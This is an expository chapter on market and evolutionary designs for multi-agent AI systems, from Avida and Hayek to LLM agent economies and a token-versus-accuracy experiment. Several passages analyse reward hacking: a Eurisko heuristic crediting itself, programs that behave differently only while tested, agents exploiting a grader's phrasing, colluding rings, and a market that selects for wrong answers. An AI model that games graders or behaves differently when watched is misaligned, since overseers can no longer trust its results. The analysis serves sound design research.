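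No population evolved nine specialists, one for each of the nine pools. Chow's explanation is that some functions are so easy to evolve and perform that a program gains by adding them to whatever it already does, even when many other programs use the same pool. This leaves fewer unused pools for a new species. In the population with six species, for instance, one species drew on five pools while another used only one. The hardest functions also tended to go unperformed, because every pool gave the same reward per unit. EQU rarely evolved unless its reward was far larger than the others.

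Limited resource pools can even make individual agents lose skills. When Chow began a run with a program that already performed all nine functions, its descendants split into four species and lost functions as they specialised. By the end of that run, no two species used the same pool. This suits a designer who wants a population to cover many kinds of work, but not one who wants a single agent that can do everything. Chow notes that breeding an all-rounder requires capping what a program can earn from any one function and giving larger rewards for functions that take longer to evolve.

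### What each resource favours

All of these systems made processor time or the opportunity to copy scarce, so what survived depended more on the rule for allocating the resource than on the resource itself.

| Rule | What it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal processor time for every agent | Short programs that copy quickly | Agents drop any part they can borrow from a neighbour |
| Processor time in proportion to memory held | Economical copying at any length | Agents can claim memory they don't use |
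| A fixed bonus for each completed task | Agents that combine many skills | Hard tasks go unsolved if no easier ones pay |
| A bonus from a pool that runs down | Several kinds of specialist | One fast copier wins if the pools overflow |

Penalising computation can also make agents behave differently when they are being tested. Cicala and colleagues reduced a program's chance of interacting according to the number of steps it took to compute its polynomial. The penalty applied only during the test, so programs evolved that branched to a shorter path there. They still had to give correct answers, so they were saving steps rather than cheating. But the designer can no longer assume that an agent behaves the same way outside the test. Penalising running time everywhere would remove that particular incentive.

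The basic supply of processor time in Avida may matter as much as the rewards. Every program gets it, and it cannot run out, so a program that performs no rewarded function can still copy itself. That is why the populations with nearly empty pools could survive without performing any functions. If a designer had cut off the basic supply to make programs earn all their processor time, the population in these experiments would have died before it evolved a rewarded function, because the ancestor could not perform any logic functions and no single mutation could give it one.

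## Having agents pay one another for their part in a task

An Avida program computes a logic function alone, so it is clear which program to reward. But many jobs take several steps, which different agents may handle. Suppose one agent finds a company's annual report, another extracts the sales figures, and a third uses them to answer a customer's question. The customer pays only for the answer. If all the money goes to the third agent, the other two can't cover their upkeep, and once they go bankrupt the third has nothing to work from. If every agent present gets an equal share, an agent can cover its upkeep without contributing to the answer.

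Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, considers it for systems in which long sequences of rules fire between rewards. The designer could pay for each step, but would then need to know which steps are useful, and each extra payment would give the agents another thing to exploit. Alternatively, the agents can pay one another. Each agent buys the unfinished work from the one before it, improves it and sells it on, so the designer has to price only the final result.

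### Holland's bucket brigade

*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) described an early version of this scheme for classifier systems, which are programs made of many simple rules. When current messages match a rule's condition, the rule can post its own message, which may trigger other rules or make the system act in its environment.

Every rule has a strength, which works like a bank balance. Rules whose conditions match compete for the right to act by bidding

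bid = c × r × s

where s is the rule's strength, r is how specific its condition is, and c is a constant such as 1/8. Only the highest bidders act. A winner loses the amount of its bid, which goes in equal parts to the rules whose messages it responded to. If the environment pays a reward at that moment, all the active rules share it equally.

Suppose a rule's action always brings in an amount u. Each time it wins, its strength changes to

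s(next) = s − crs + u

and stops changing once its bid, crs, equals u. By then the rule is bidding what its action is worth, so the rules that prepared the way for it receive that amount and adjust their own bids in turn. The reward travels back along the sequence without any rule having to remember more than one step.

The money travels back slowly, though. A rule that acts n steps before the reward receives nothing from it until the whole sequence has been repeated roughly n times. Holland's solution was a general rule that stays active throughout a plan, such as a "going home" rule that is active from departure to arrival, whatever errands come between. This rule collects a share of the reward at the end, and the next time the plan runs, it pays some of that share to the rule that started the plan.

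Holland also considered a parasitic rule, which posts the message that triggers a second rule without doing the work that should accompany the message. This usually fails if the second rule also checks the environment, because the second rule doesn't act when nothing has changed, and the parasite gets nothing back for the bid it paid. But Holland left aside the case in which the parasite and the rule that does the work are active at the same time, where dividing rewards equally causes problems.

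Suppose three rules share a reward of 12, earning 4 each. A fourth rule becomes active alongside them and cuts the reward to 8, so each of the four gets 2. The fourth rule makes a profit if its bid is below 2, although the system would be better off without it. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, call this a tragedy of the commons and think such failures of ownership are why classifier systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules. Holland's "going home" rule benefits from the same weakness, since it gets a share for being active when the reward arrives, whatever it contributed.

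### Eurisko and the conservation of money

A more blatant case occurred in Eurisko, a discovery program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s. Eurisko consisted of heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which created and judged others. Each heuristic had a score for how interesting it was, and those with higher scores got more processing time. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) describes how one heuristic reached the maximum score by listing itself as a creator of whatever the system judged interesting.

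Lenat put certain heuristics on a protected level where the others couldn't change them. Miller and Drexler objected that this works only if every heuristic that awards scores is on the protected level, and then a large part of the system can no longer improve. Forbidding heuristics from rewarding themselves would not be enough, because two of them could reward each other. A heuristic could also send resources back to a judge that happened to score it highly. Miller and Drexler call this a kickback, although its purpose is to give that judge more influence, not to change how it scores.

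The underlying problem was that agents could award credit without giving anything up. Miller and Drexler proposed a currency that agents can pass on but not create, so every payment reduces the payer's balance. If a ring of agents passes 100 units around, it still has only those 100 units, minus upkeep. Unless someone outside the ring pays for something, all its members eventually go broke. Because this doesn't require a judge who can recognise a useless ring, it is much more robust than a list of forbidden tricks.

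### Baum's Hayek machine

Eric Baum built a learning system on these principles and named it after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that market prices can coordinate people without a central planner. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) presented the first version. In its market, the agent with the highest estimate of future reward acted next, and new agents could enter only if they had a higher expected value than their direct competitors.

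In the version Baum and Durdanovic tested, the system auctions the entire simulated world to one agent at a time. Each agent simulates its program on the current state and estimates the value of the state it would reach. It bids that estimate, or its whole balance if that is less. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, acts on the world, keeps any reward and later receives the next winner's bid. If the current owner bids the most, it keeps the world at no cost because it pays itself.

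In this arrangement, everything of value has an owner, agents trade only voluntarily, and every payment goes to another agent. If all the agents also refuse unprofitable deals, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the population as a whole gets from the world. In Tierra, by contrast, nobody owned the copying routines, so parasites could use them without giving anything in return. The agents in Hayek start as random code and make many bad deals, but those that keep making them lose their money to other agents and disappear.

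An agent with more than ten times the standard opening balance creates a mutated copy of itself and pays the copy's opening balance out of its own. In return, it receives a tenth of the copy's profits and a small fixed sum. An agent leaves the population when its balance falls below the opening amount, and its remaining money goes back to its creator. The system also charges agents a small amount for every instruction they execute.

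The main test was Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. One stack is a template, and the other three hold the same blocks, jumbled. The agents must rebuild the template on a particular stack, moving one block at a time from the top of a stack, and then declare that they have finished. They receive a reward equal to the template's height if the stack matches it, and nothing if it doesn't or they take too long.

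Training began with single blocks, and the puzzles grew as the agents succeeded. The best run solved almost 90 per cent of puzzles with a template 200 blocks high. It used hundreds of agents in sequence, with a single payment at the end. No other learning method that Baum and Durdanovic tried got beyond eight blocks, even on an easier version that did not require the learner to recognise when it had finished.

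The agents had divided up the work. A few removed wrong blocks, about a thousand added correct ones in different ways, and some specialised in declaring the puzzle finished. Most bid more when more blocks were in place, so the agent that would make the most progress tended to win each auction. The bids therefore reflected progress towards a reward that was still hundreds of auctions away.

Hayek reached this point with the help of a function, built into its agents' programming language, that counted the correct blocks. Without it, the agents evolved an approximate version and solved puzzles of about 50 blocks. The small early puzzles also helped, in much the same way as the simpler logic functions in Avida. An earlier version of Hayek needed even more guidance. Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, reported that it learned to solve Blocks World puzzles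 of any size when given simple features and a reward for partial progress.

Payments between agents can preserve a useful step once an agent has found it, but they don't ensure that an agent will find it. Hayek learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and then stopped improving. Each further gain required a longer sequence of moves that didn't undo earlier progress, and random variation was too unlikely to find such a sequence.

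Baum and Durdanovic also deliberately broke the rules of their economy while keeping the same task. When new agents arrived with money from outside, or a programming error created money, the agents quickly learned to exploit the source and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When the charge for executing instructions was too high, the population collapsed into essentially random agents. When the system chose auction winners at random, with better odds for higher bids, it never solved puzzles of more than six blocks. These comparisons are better evidence that the accounting rules matter than the 200-block result is, because that result also depended on a suitable programming language and a carefully graded series of puzzles.

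### Economy of Minds

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, brought the idea to large language models in June 2026. All the agents in a population use the same underlying model, whose weights never change, and differ in their prompts. Most are deliberately incomplete, with a single role, a single tool or a very short limit on what they can write. A task then proceeds as follows:

1. Each agent checks whether the current state of the work meets its wake-up condition. In the runs that Qi and colleagues trace in detail, the language model makes this judgement from the agent's prompt and the work so far.
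2. Of the agents that wake up, the one with the highest bid acts. An agent's bid is a fixed number that it keeps for life.
3. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner. The first winner in a task has no predecessor and pays "the house", which means the money leaves the population.
4. The auctions continue until the task ends, and the last agent to act receives the reward for the result.
5. At regular intervals, every agent pays the same upkeep, and bankrupt agents leave.
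6. New agents fill the gaps. Some have a mutated version of a rich agent's prompt, while others have a failed agent's prompt, amended to correct what went wrong.

If W is an agent's balance, b the winning bid and r any reward, the transfer in step 3 is

W(winner) ← W(winner) − b + r
W(previous winner) ← W(previous winner) + b

A newcomer gets its bid the first time it wakes up. The system looks at the other agents that are awake and sets

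b(newcomer) = highest competing bid + ε

where ε is a small random amount above zero. The newcomer is therefore certain to win its first auction, so the system tries it at least once. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose bids, giving every agent the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth as Holland had done. The fixed bids worked best. They see this as consistent with Baum's earlier finding that bids which keep adjusting can produce speculative bubbles.

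### Who pays when the answer is wrong

Suppose three agents with bids of 2, 4 and 7 act in that order on a task with a reward of 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives if the answer is right | Profit if right | Profit if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 3 | −7 |

When the answer is right, the agents' profits add up to 8, the reward minus the 2 paid to the house. When it is wrong, the first two agents still earn the same amount and the third bears the entire loss, even if it did its part perfectly and the mistake was in the first agent's plan.

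Bad plans hurt the first agent only by bankrupting later agents. The third agent breaks even when the answer is right 70 per cent of the time. If it starts with 20 units and the first agent's plans are always bad, it goes bankrupt at the third failure. If the best remaining agent for the last step bids only 3, the second agent pays 4 and receives 3, so it starts losing money too. Eventually the first agent has no buyer willing to pay enough for its plans. As in the bucket brigade, the signal moves back one agent at a time, and here it may bankrupt some good agents on the way. A good third agent can't lower its bid, so it can protect itself only by not waking up when the plan is bad.

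The auction gives some protection against idle middlemen. An agent that does nothing can get between the second and third agents only by outbidding the third, say with 7.1. It then pays 7.1 to the second agent, receives 7 from the third, and loses 0.1 every time. But if the third agent acts only when it sees a note saying the work has been checked, another agent can bid 5, write the note without checking anything, collect 7 and make a profit of 2. Whether it keeps profiting this way depends on how well the third agent can judge what it is buying, a problem that also arises in markets with outside customers.

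Money is also less strictly conserved than in Hayek. Each new agent starts with a set balance, and the published algorithm does not show its parent paying for it. A newcomer that bids too much passes some of this new money to the agent before it, which may then look more useful than it is. The algorithm limits this effect by removing any agent that goes bankrupt during a task, restoring the survivors' earlier balances and running the task again. But payments the newcomer made in earlier tasks still stand.

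### How well the populations performed

Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of work: competition mathematics from the MATH benchmark, questions about company filings, open-ended scientific problems, designing computations for an AI chip, and Cloudcast, a programming task where agents try to reduce the cost of sending data between cloud computing centres. They compared the populations with several other methods. ReAct is a single complete agent with access to all the tools. In GEA, complete agents share experience and evolve without a market. In Multi-Agent Debate, limited agents discuss the task without auctions or bankruptcy. OpenEvolve is an evolutionary coding agent.

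On MATH, a population built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B reached a mean accuracy of 43.9 per cent across runs, well below the 51.9 per cent that one complete agent with the same model scores. The most prominent result is from the best run, in which the population rose from 15.9 per cent to 57.0 per cent.

| Task | Population's mean | Population's best | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, accuracy | 43.9% | 57.0% | One complete agent: 51.9% |
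| Financial research, accuracy | 52.5% | 65.0% | One complete agent: 45.0% |
| Scientific research, accuracy | 8.5% | 20.0% | GEA: mean 1.8%, best 5.0% |
| Cloudcast, cost (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | OpenEvolve: 930 |

For scientific research, the mean and best figures cover several checkpoints during the population's evolution, so the mean includes versions that had not finished improving. If the MATH mean does too, it understates what a finished population can do. But the best of several results overstates what to expect from the next run. The single agent's MATH figure is the model's officially published score, not the result of a repeated run alongside the populations. With Gemma-2-9B, another small model, the corresponding figures were close, at 45.1 per cent for the population and 44.3 per cent for the complete agent.

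On the financial tasks, the population did better both on average and in its best run. In the main comparison, it scored 60 per cent after training, against 50 per cent for both GEA and Multi-Agent Debate, but the test had only 20 tasks, so the ten-point lead amounts to two tasks. Scientific research also had 20 test tasks, and the difference between the best runs was four correct answers against one.

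The gap is larger on Cloudcast, where the population reached a cost of 673 in 30 rounds, compared with 930 for OpenEvolve in 300. Qi and colleagues describe 673 as the average of three attempts in one passage and as the best cost in another. Repeatedly sampling from a group of agents that didn't evolve got no lower than 999. On chip design, the measure was energy use multiplied by running time, averaged over 24 computations. The population reached 39.3, compared with 43.1 for a complete agent using the same model and 80.2 for DOSA, a specialised method that doesn't use a language model. Qi and colleagues give no separate best figure for this average.

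It is still unclear whether a market is a good use of computing power. In the scientific and Cloudcast runs, every living agent makes a wake-up judgement at every step, even if it never acts. John (2026) describes populations of 10 to 17 agents in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article for the Harvard institute where some of the researchers work. He says the team plans to compare such a population with a stronger model, and with a single model that gets more time to think, at equal computing budgets.

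### Which parts of the economy mattered

The ablations, in which Qi and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time, are more informative about the market itself. On financial research they found:

| Version | Mean accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No copying of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No amended versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

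Removing the auctions lowered the average score by 4.5 points. Removing either source of new agents lowered it much further, to below the 45 per cent that the population scored before any training. Most of the improvement in this test therefore seems to depend on how the system generates new prompts, and less of it on the auctions.

That complicates the claim that economic selection produced the gains. A language model uses information about an agent's failure when it amends the agent's prompt, so the new version may be better before selection acts on it. A neutral run could separate this effect from selection, but the ablations don't include one. GEA comes closest, since it improves its agents without a market. It scored 50 per cent on the financial tasks, not far below the full system's mean.

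Qi and colleagues varied upkeep and rewards on MATH. Raising upkeep tenfold lowered the mean score from 43.9 to 41.8 per cent. Cutting rewards to a fifth of their original size lowered it to 39.0, and quadrupling them lowered it to 40.9. The best runs fell further, from 57.0 per cent to between 44.0 and 47.0. Populations that started with the easy training problems finished at about 57 per cent, compared with about 47 for those that started with the hard ones, which fits the experience with Avida and Hayek.

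The evolved prompts are also evidence, because a person can read them. In the scientific run, descendants of one agent were responsible for nine of the eleven successful training tasks. That agent's original prompt had four general instructions about working carefully. Five generations later, the prompt had eight, including instructions to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns before starting and to substitute the result back into the original equations. These are sensible habits in any science, and the lineage used them on problems from pharmacology to spectroscopy.

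As this lineage learned to check its own work, separate checking agents woke up less often. An early success took ten steps and used all five roles, with three rounds of checking, while a later one took three steps with no rounds of checking. This is efficient if the agent's own checks are good, but the population can lose an independent check without anyone deciding to remove it.

When the researchers added an agent with access to every tool to the financial population, it also failed to take over. It multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while the lineages specialising in company filings and web searches grew to five to eight agents each. The generalist's prompt had filled with broad warnings, while the specialists' prompts had become more specific about common errors in their own work.

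### What the bids converge to

Qi and colleagues prove a theorem about where the bids end up. Let x be a situation that keeps recurring, such as a mathematics problem with a finished plan but no calculation. Let V(a, x) be what agent a can expect to receive if it acts in x, counting both any immediate reward and the next winner's bid. V\*(x) is the highest such value that any eligible agent could achieve. Finally, β(x) is the highest bid among agents that go on winning in x indefinitely without going bankrupt. Then, with probability 1,

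V\*(x) − ε_max ≤ β(x) ≤ V\*(x)

where ε_max is the largest amount by which a newcomer can outbid its competitors. In other words, the top surviving bid ends up within ε_max of the best achievable payoff.

The upper limit holds because an agent that bids more than it can expect to receive loses money on average and eventually goes bankrupt. The lower limit holds because a bid that is too low lets a newcomer bid slightly more and still profit. Any one newcomer may fail through bad luck, but with endless attempts one will survive.

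The proof assumes that the situation recurs forever, but the experiments trained on between 30 and 100 tasks, or on 30 rounds in the case of Cloudcast. It also assumes that payoffs have upper and lower limits and that their distribution doesn't change over time. But part of an agent's payoff is the next agent's bid, which changes whenever that next agent is replaced, so the theorem applies most naturally to a chain whose later agents have already settled. Finally, the proof assumes that whenever the surviving bids are too low, there is some chance that the next new agent will be nearly as good as the best possible one. That is a strong assumption when a language model creates new agents by rewriting prompts, and Hayek failed to finish Rubik's cube because good variants were too hard to find.

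The theorem implies that the comfortable profits in the chain with bids of 2, 4 and 7 won't last. If the final step reliably earns 10, newcomers will push the bid for it towards 10. The second agent then receives almost 10, so competitors push up the bid for its place too, and then the bid for the first agent's place. Most of the reward ends up with the house, and the agents keep just enough to cover their upkeep.

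### When the payment rule can be exploited

In this theorem, payoff means whatever the payment rule pays, which may differ from what the designer wanted. Suppose two agents compete for the final step, where an accepted answer earns 10. An honest agent gets 80 per cent of answers right, so it can expect 8. Another agent has found a phrasing that makes the grader accept 95 per cent of its answers, right or wrong, so it can expect 9.5. The exploiter can bid 9 at a profit, but the honest agent would lose money at that price. Under the theorem, the surviving bids should approach 9.5 and the best exploiter should hold the position.

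The payments between agents spread the damage. The agent before the exploiter now receives 9 for its work, compared with at most 8 from an honest buyer, so it profits from producing whatever the exploiter can use. The whole chain may soon adapt to the loophole. Conservation of money doesn't prevent this, because the money comes from the grader and isn't created inside the population.

Other results in the same paper don't close the gap. Qi and colleagues prove that "malicious" agents go bankrupt, but they define a malicious agent as one whose bid exceeds its expected payoff, and the exploiter's bid doesn't. They also show that a group of colluding agents must die out if every part of it that could survive loses money in its dealings with outsiders. They acknowledge that a group that breaks even or profits may persist and even form a monopoly. A third theorem, on why rewarding only the outcome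 can be enough, assumes that the reward matches the task.

The results are only as trustworthy as the grading, and some of the five tasks are easier to game than others. MATH problems have definite answers, and the researchers froze the population and tested its accuracy at every level of difficulty. An agent could still earn by guessing well or recalling answers the underlying model had seen in training, but it would be hard to profit from a persuasive wrong answer. Financial questions are harder to grade because a figure can be correct for the wrong year or the wrong part of a company. The specialists' evolved prompts include warnings against these mistakes, which suggests the grading penalised at least some of them.

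Open-ended scientific answers leave more room for gaming. The successful answers in training had scores such as 0.70 and 0.80, so an answer could earn credit without being fully correct. Selection could therefore favour answers that appear to meet the marking criteria. Substituting results back into the equations is evidence of real skill, but stating the governing principle could improve an answer or merely make it look better to a grader.

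The chip design and Cloudcast tasks are scored by simulators, so agents can't raise their scores through flattery, but the simulators can be wrong. The agents earned money by improving a simulated score, and the reported results use the same kind of score. For Cloudcast, it came from five fixed scenarios, so a program could become very good at those five without getting better at sending data elsewhere. The chip designs are more reassuring because, on the hardest computations, the agents repeatedly arrived at a way of keeping partial results in fast memory that engineers already knew to be effective, though nobody had given it to them as a template.

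For mathematics, finance and science, the researchers tested the populations on new questions, which guards against memorised solutions. But they kept the same grading method, so an agent that had learned to exploit the grader would have scored well on the test too.

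## Setting prices, and what happens to qualities that have no price

The money agents pay one another comes from an outside customer, so however carefully they set their payments, it can only reward what that customer pays for. Most work has more qualities than anyone can put a price on. An answer can be correct, quick, polite and cheap to produce, and a designer who prices only one or two of these qualities has to hope that the others will be good enough without a price.

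In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues ran their market for arithmetic answers under two sets of prices. One set produced agents that were nearly always right, and the other produced agents that were wrong nine times out of ten.

### One task, two sets of prices

Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new five-digit numbers each time. They all used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. The researchers turned off the model's separate reasoning mode, so any working had to appear in the output. The agents had only one tool, which they used to submit the answer.

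The first 20 prompts were rewrites of a two-sentence original, which told the model that it worked for a service that answers arithmetic questions and should submit its answer with the tool. The original gave no advice on how to do the sums.

Agents in the two markets began with 1,000 units and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 and tokens were free. In the token market, each output token cost 1 unit and wrong answers were not fined. A third, neutral condition had no money. Each round, the system removed two randomly chosen agents and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen parents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, using the same ten sets of questions.

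| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral run | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Every run of the accuracy market finished with higher accuracy and higher token use than every run of the token market.

### What the prices reward

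If a is the share of questions an agent gets right and t is the number of tokens it uses per answer, its average profit per round is

accuracy market: 100 − 500(1 − a)
token market: 100 − t

An agent therefore breaks even in the accuracy market when it gets 80 per cent of answers right, and in the token market when it uses 100 tokens per answer.

At the start, the two markets were about equally harsh. An agent with 37 per cent accuracy loses 215 units a round on average in the accuracy market, and one that uses 309 tokens loses 209 in the token market, so either would use up its opening balance in round 5. By the end, agents in the accuracy market were much better off. An agent with 94 per cent accuracy makes 70 units a round and can continue indefinitely, but one that uses 160 tokens still loses 60 and goes bankrupt in round 17. The average agent in the token market was therefore still drawing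 down its opening balance after 25 rounds of selection. This fits the turnover, which averaged 1.99 agents per round in the token market and 0.74 in the accuracy market.

Another difference is that the accuracy market stops rewarding improvement once an agent gets every answer right, since every such agent earns the maximum of 100 a round. In the token market, each token saved adds to profit. The system picks parents from the five most profitable agents, so an agent that has already cut its working to two lines will lose its place among them if enough others manage with one.

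The family trees show that the token market selected strongly. On average, only 1.3 of the 20 founding agents had descendants at the end, and in eight of the ten runs the whole population came from a single founder. In the neutral runs, which had almost the same turnover, 6.7 founding lineages survived on average and no run ended with only one. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the takeovers. The accuracy market kept 5.1 lineages on average. The largest lineage made up 93 per cent of the final population in the token market, 47 per cent in the accuracy market and 32 per cent in the neutral runs.

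### Why accuracy collapsed

The token market paid 100 units for every answer, correct or not, so accuracy had no direct effect on an agent's survival. But this model rarely multiplies five-digit numbers correctly unless it writes out the steps, and writing them out uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was nearly as high in the neutral run, at 0.78, so selection did not create it.

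With no direct selection on accuracy, the breeder's equation for two traits reduces to

change in accuracy = C × β

where C is the heritable covariance of accuracy and token use, and β is the strength of selection on token use. C was positive because prompts that encouraged long working tended to produce right answers. β was negative because tokens cost money. Their product is a fall in accuracy, which in the experiment came to about 1.8 percentage points for every ten tokens saved.

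The agents took the money and gave useless answers, but they could not have set out to exploit the market, because they didn't know how it paid. The model that rewrote their prompts didn't know the prices either. It wrote some prompts that encouraged work and some that discouraged it, and the agents whose prompts discouraged work stayed solvent longer.

In the accuracy market, the evolved prompts included "work through each problem step by step" and "double-check your calculations". In the token market, one began "You are a silent calculator", and others included "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory". None of these is an instruction to answer wrongly, and a person might well write the same thing for a program that could multiply without writing out the steps.

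The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues is best read as a demonstration that selection can lower an unpriced quality without any agent intending it, rather than as the discovery of a surprising correlation. They chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy depended on written working, and a sceptic could say that the result was built in, since anyone who pays for answers without checking them will get bad ones. The practical worry is about correlations that a designer doesn't know about. Pilgrim and colleagues mention models that became broadly misaligned after further training on insecure computer code, a side effect few people would have guessed in advance.

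Even a known correlation between two traits can fail to predict how selection on one will change the other. Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) used the breeder's equation to predict how field mustard plants would change when bred only for height. Taller plants tended to have larger flowers, so the equation predicted larger flowers in the tall line and smaller ones in the short line. Instead, flowers grew larger in the short line and hardly changed in the tall one. The equation did predict the right direction of change for most of the scent compounds. Selection also changed the quantities in the equation. In the tall line, the heritable variance of height fell from about 23 to 2.8 square centimetres.

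With agents, the designer can sometimes change the correlation on purpose. If the arithmetic agents had been able to use a calculator, their short answers could also have been correct. Charging for tokens would then probably have reduced accuracy much less, although it might still have harmed some other quality that depended on length.

### How much of the change was selection

In the neutral run, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent even though no agent earned or lost anything. This gain of 29 points is about half the 57 points gained in the accuracy market, so mutation bias could account for part of that market's improvement. But the rise in the neutral run may have been chance, because it was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for running twelve tests (p = 0.117).

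Selection still seems to have improved accuracy, which ended significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral run. The accuracy market also replaced fewer than half as many agents, which gave any bias in the rewriting fewer chances to act. Subtracting the neutral run's gain may therefore understate the effect of selection. The experiment doesn't establish that selection for accuracy made the agents wordier, because the final token figures of 443 and 383 are not significantly different.

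The collapse in the token market is the more reliable of the two results, because any such bias would have worked against selection there. The neutral run drifted towards longer and more accurate answers, while the token market moved towards shorter and less accurate ones and ended 57 points below the neutral run in accuracy.

Language models can produce little variety when they rewrite something repeatedly. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to make 300 successive changes to small programs that steer an agent around a grid. They accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87 per cent of 150 chains of changes, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures, and the typical chain had about 10. A conventional method that replaced a random piece of each program with random code produced about 143.

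Chains averaged 1.7 structures when the instruction asked for a program "with a small mutation applied", but 140 when it asked for "exploratory modifications". Gurkan and colleagues also found that seemingly equivalent wordings could give very different results, and that some models explored far more than others.

They studied programs, and prompts may behave differently. Still, a neutral run is informative only about the model and rewriting instruction it used. Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted their rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds during a pilot. A different instruction might have produced fewer terse prompts for the token market to select, or fewer careful ones for the accuracy market.

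The study's simple design also limits it. It used one model and one kind of task, and the agents didn't trade or communicate. The two markets differed in two ways at once, since only one had fines and only the other charged for tokens. No condition priced both qualities, though Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing this as a follow-up. They have published their code, prompts and transcripts, but as of early December 2026 no other group appears to have published a replication or a reply.

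### A hypothetical market that prices both

Simple arithmetic gives some idea of what the missing condition might show. The calculation below is an illustration and not a result of the experiment. It treats the final populations as two fixed types of agent. The careful type gets 94 per cent of answers right and uses 443 tokens, while the careless type gets 10 per cent right and uses 160. Each answer still pays 100 units. With a token price of q and a fine of F for each wrong answer, the average profits per round are

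careful: 100 − 443q − 0.06F
careless: 100 − 160q − 0.90F

At a token price of 0.1, careless agents lose money if the fine is above about 93, and careful agents lose money if it is above about 928. Any fine between these amounts eventually bankrupts careless agents and lets careful ones survive. The range depends heavily on the token price.

| Token price | Careless type loses money if the fine is above | Careful type breaks even if the fine is at most |
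|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | 1,667 |
| 0.1 | 93 | 928 |
| 0.2 | 76 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 22 | No fine is low enough |
| 1 | 0 (it loses money anyway) | No fine is low enough |

The range shrinks to nothing at a token price of about 0.22. Above that, the careful type can't earn enough to pay for its tokens, however small the fine. At 0.5, a fine of 20 would leave only the careless type solvent, which is the worst outcome for the customer. At a price of 1, as in the token market, both types lose money, and without a fine the careful type loses it much faster.

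To solve this problem, the designer has to pay more, because the careful type's income doesn't cover the cost of doing the work properly. A harsher fine can't raise that income. Suppose tokens really do cost 1 unit each and the market pays only for correct answers, with no fines. The careful type then breaks even at about 471 units per correct answer, and the careless type at 1,600. Any payment between those figures keeps the careful agents and removes the careless ones.

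Prices select agents by relative profit as well as by bankruptcy. The careful type is more profitable whenever the fine is more than about 337 times the token price, which means a fine above about 34 at a token price of 0.1. If the most profitable agents become parents, as in the experiment, careful agents would start to spread at that fine, well below the 93 at which careless agents start going bankrupt. The same rule applies when both types are losing money. At a token price of 1 and a fine of 500, neither can survive for long, but the careful type loses less and would still supply more of the parents.

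An agent that profits on average can still go bankrupt through bad luck. With a token price of 0.1 and a fine of 900, a careful agent makes a tiny average profit, but two mistakes in its first 14 rounds will bankrupt it. If mistakes are independent, this happens to about one careful agent in five. With a fine of 300, careful agents almost never go bankrupt, while most careless ones do in round 5. A fine near the middle of the range is therefore safer than one near the top, even though both pass the break-even test.

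The weakest assumption is that there are only two types of agent. Rewriting would produce others, perhaps one that gets 85 per cent right with 300 tokens. With a token price of 0.1 and a fine of 100, this agent makes 55 units a round and the careful one makes about 50, so selection would favour the less accurate agent. With a fine of 300, the careful agent makes more. Besides removing the worst agents, the fine determines how much accuracy is worth giving up to save a token. Ideally, it would match the customer's loss from a wrong answer.

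### Experiments that charge for length and reward accuracy

Some related systems price both qualities, but none combines bankruptcy with inheritance. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five agents spent energy on tokens and regained it by answering multiple-choice questions correctly. A correct answer earned 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on the question's difficulty, and agents that solved the same question split the reward. Wrong answers earned nothing. Agents that ran out of energy stopped working, and no agent was copied.

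Each agent ran on a different small language model. Three had about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and the others had 8 and 9 billion. The energy cost of T tokens from a model with S billion parameters was

cost = 0.015 × T × S^α

With α at 0.5, the smallest models lost 0.03 units of energy per token and the largest lost 0.045. When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three small models lasted all 30 rounds in every run. The 8-billion-parameter model lasted 14 rounds on average and the 9-billion-parameter model about 5. With α at zero, every model lost 0.015 units per token, and no agent ran out of energy.

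The second condition removed the surcharge for size, but it also halved the price for the small models and cut it to a third for the largest, so we can't tell which change saved the large models. They did not survive by using fewer tokens. Dividing energy spent by the token price shows that the largest model used about 10,000 tokens a round in both conditions. Although Hansen and colleagues had told the agents what tokens cost, changing the price changed which agents survived and had little effect on how much they wrote.

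At the uniform price, the largest model earned the least energy per unit spent, 1.51 units, while the best small model earned 2.76. However, the reported averages imply that the largest model earned the most energy per round, about 230 units, compared with roughly 120 to 200 for the others. An operator who valued the answers more than the energy might want to keep it, but the surcharge for size removed it before any other model.

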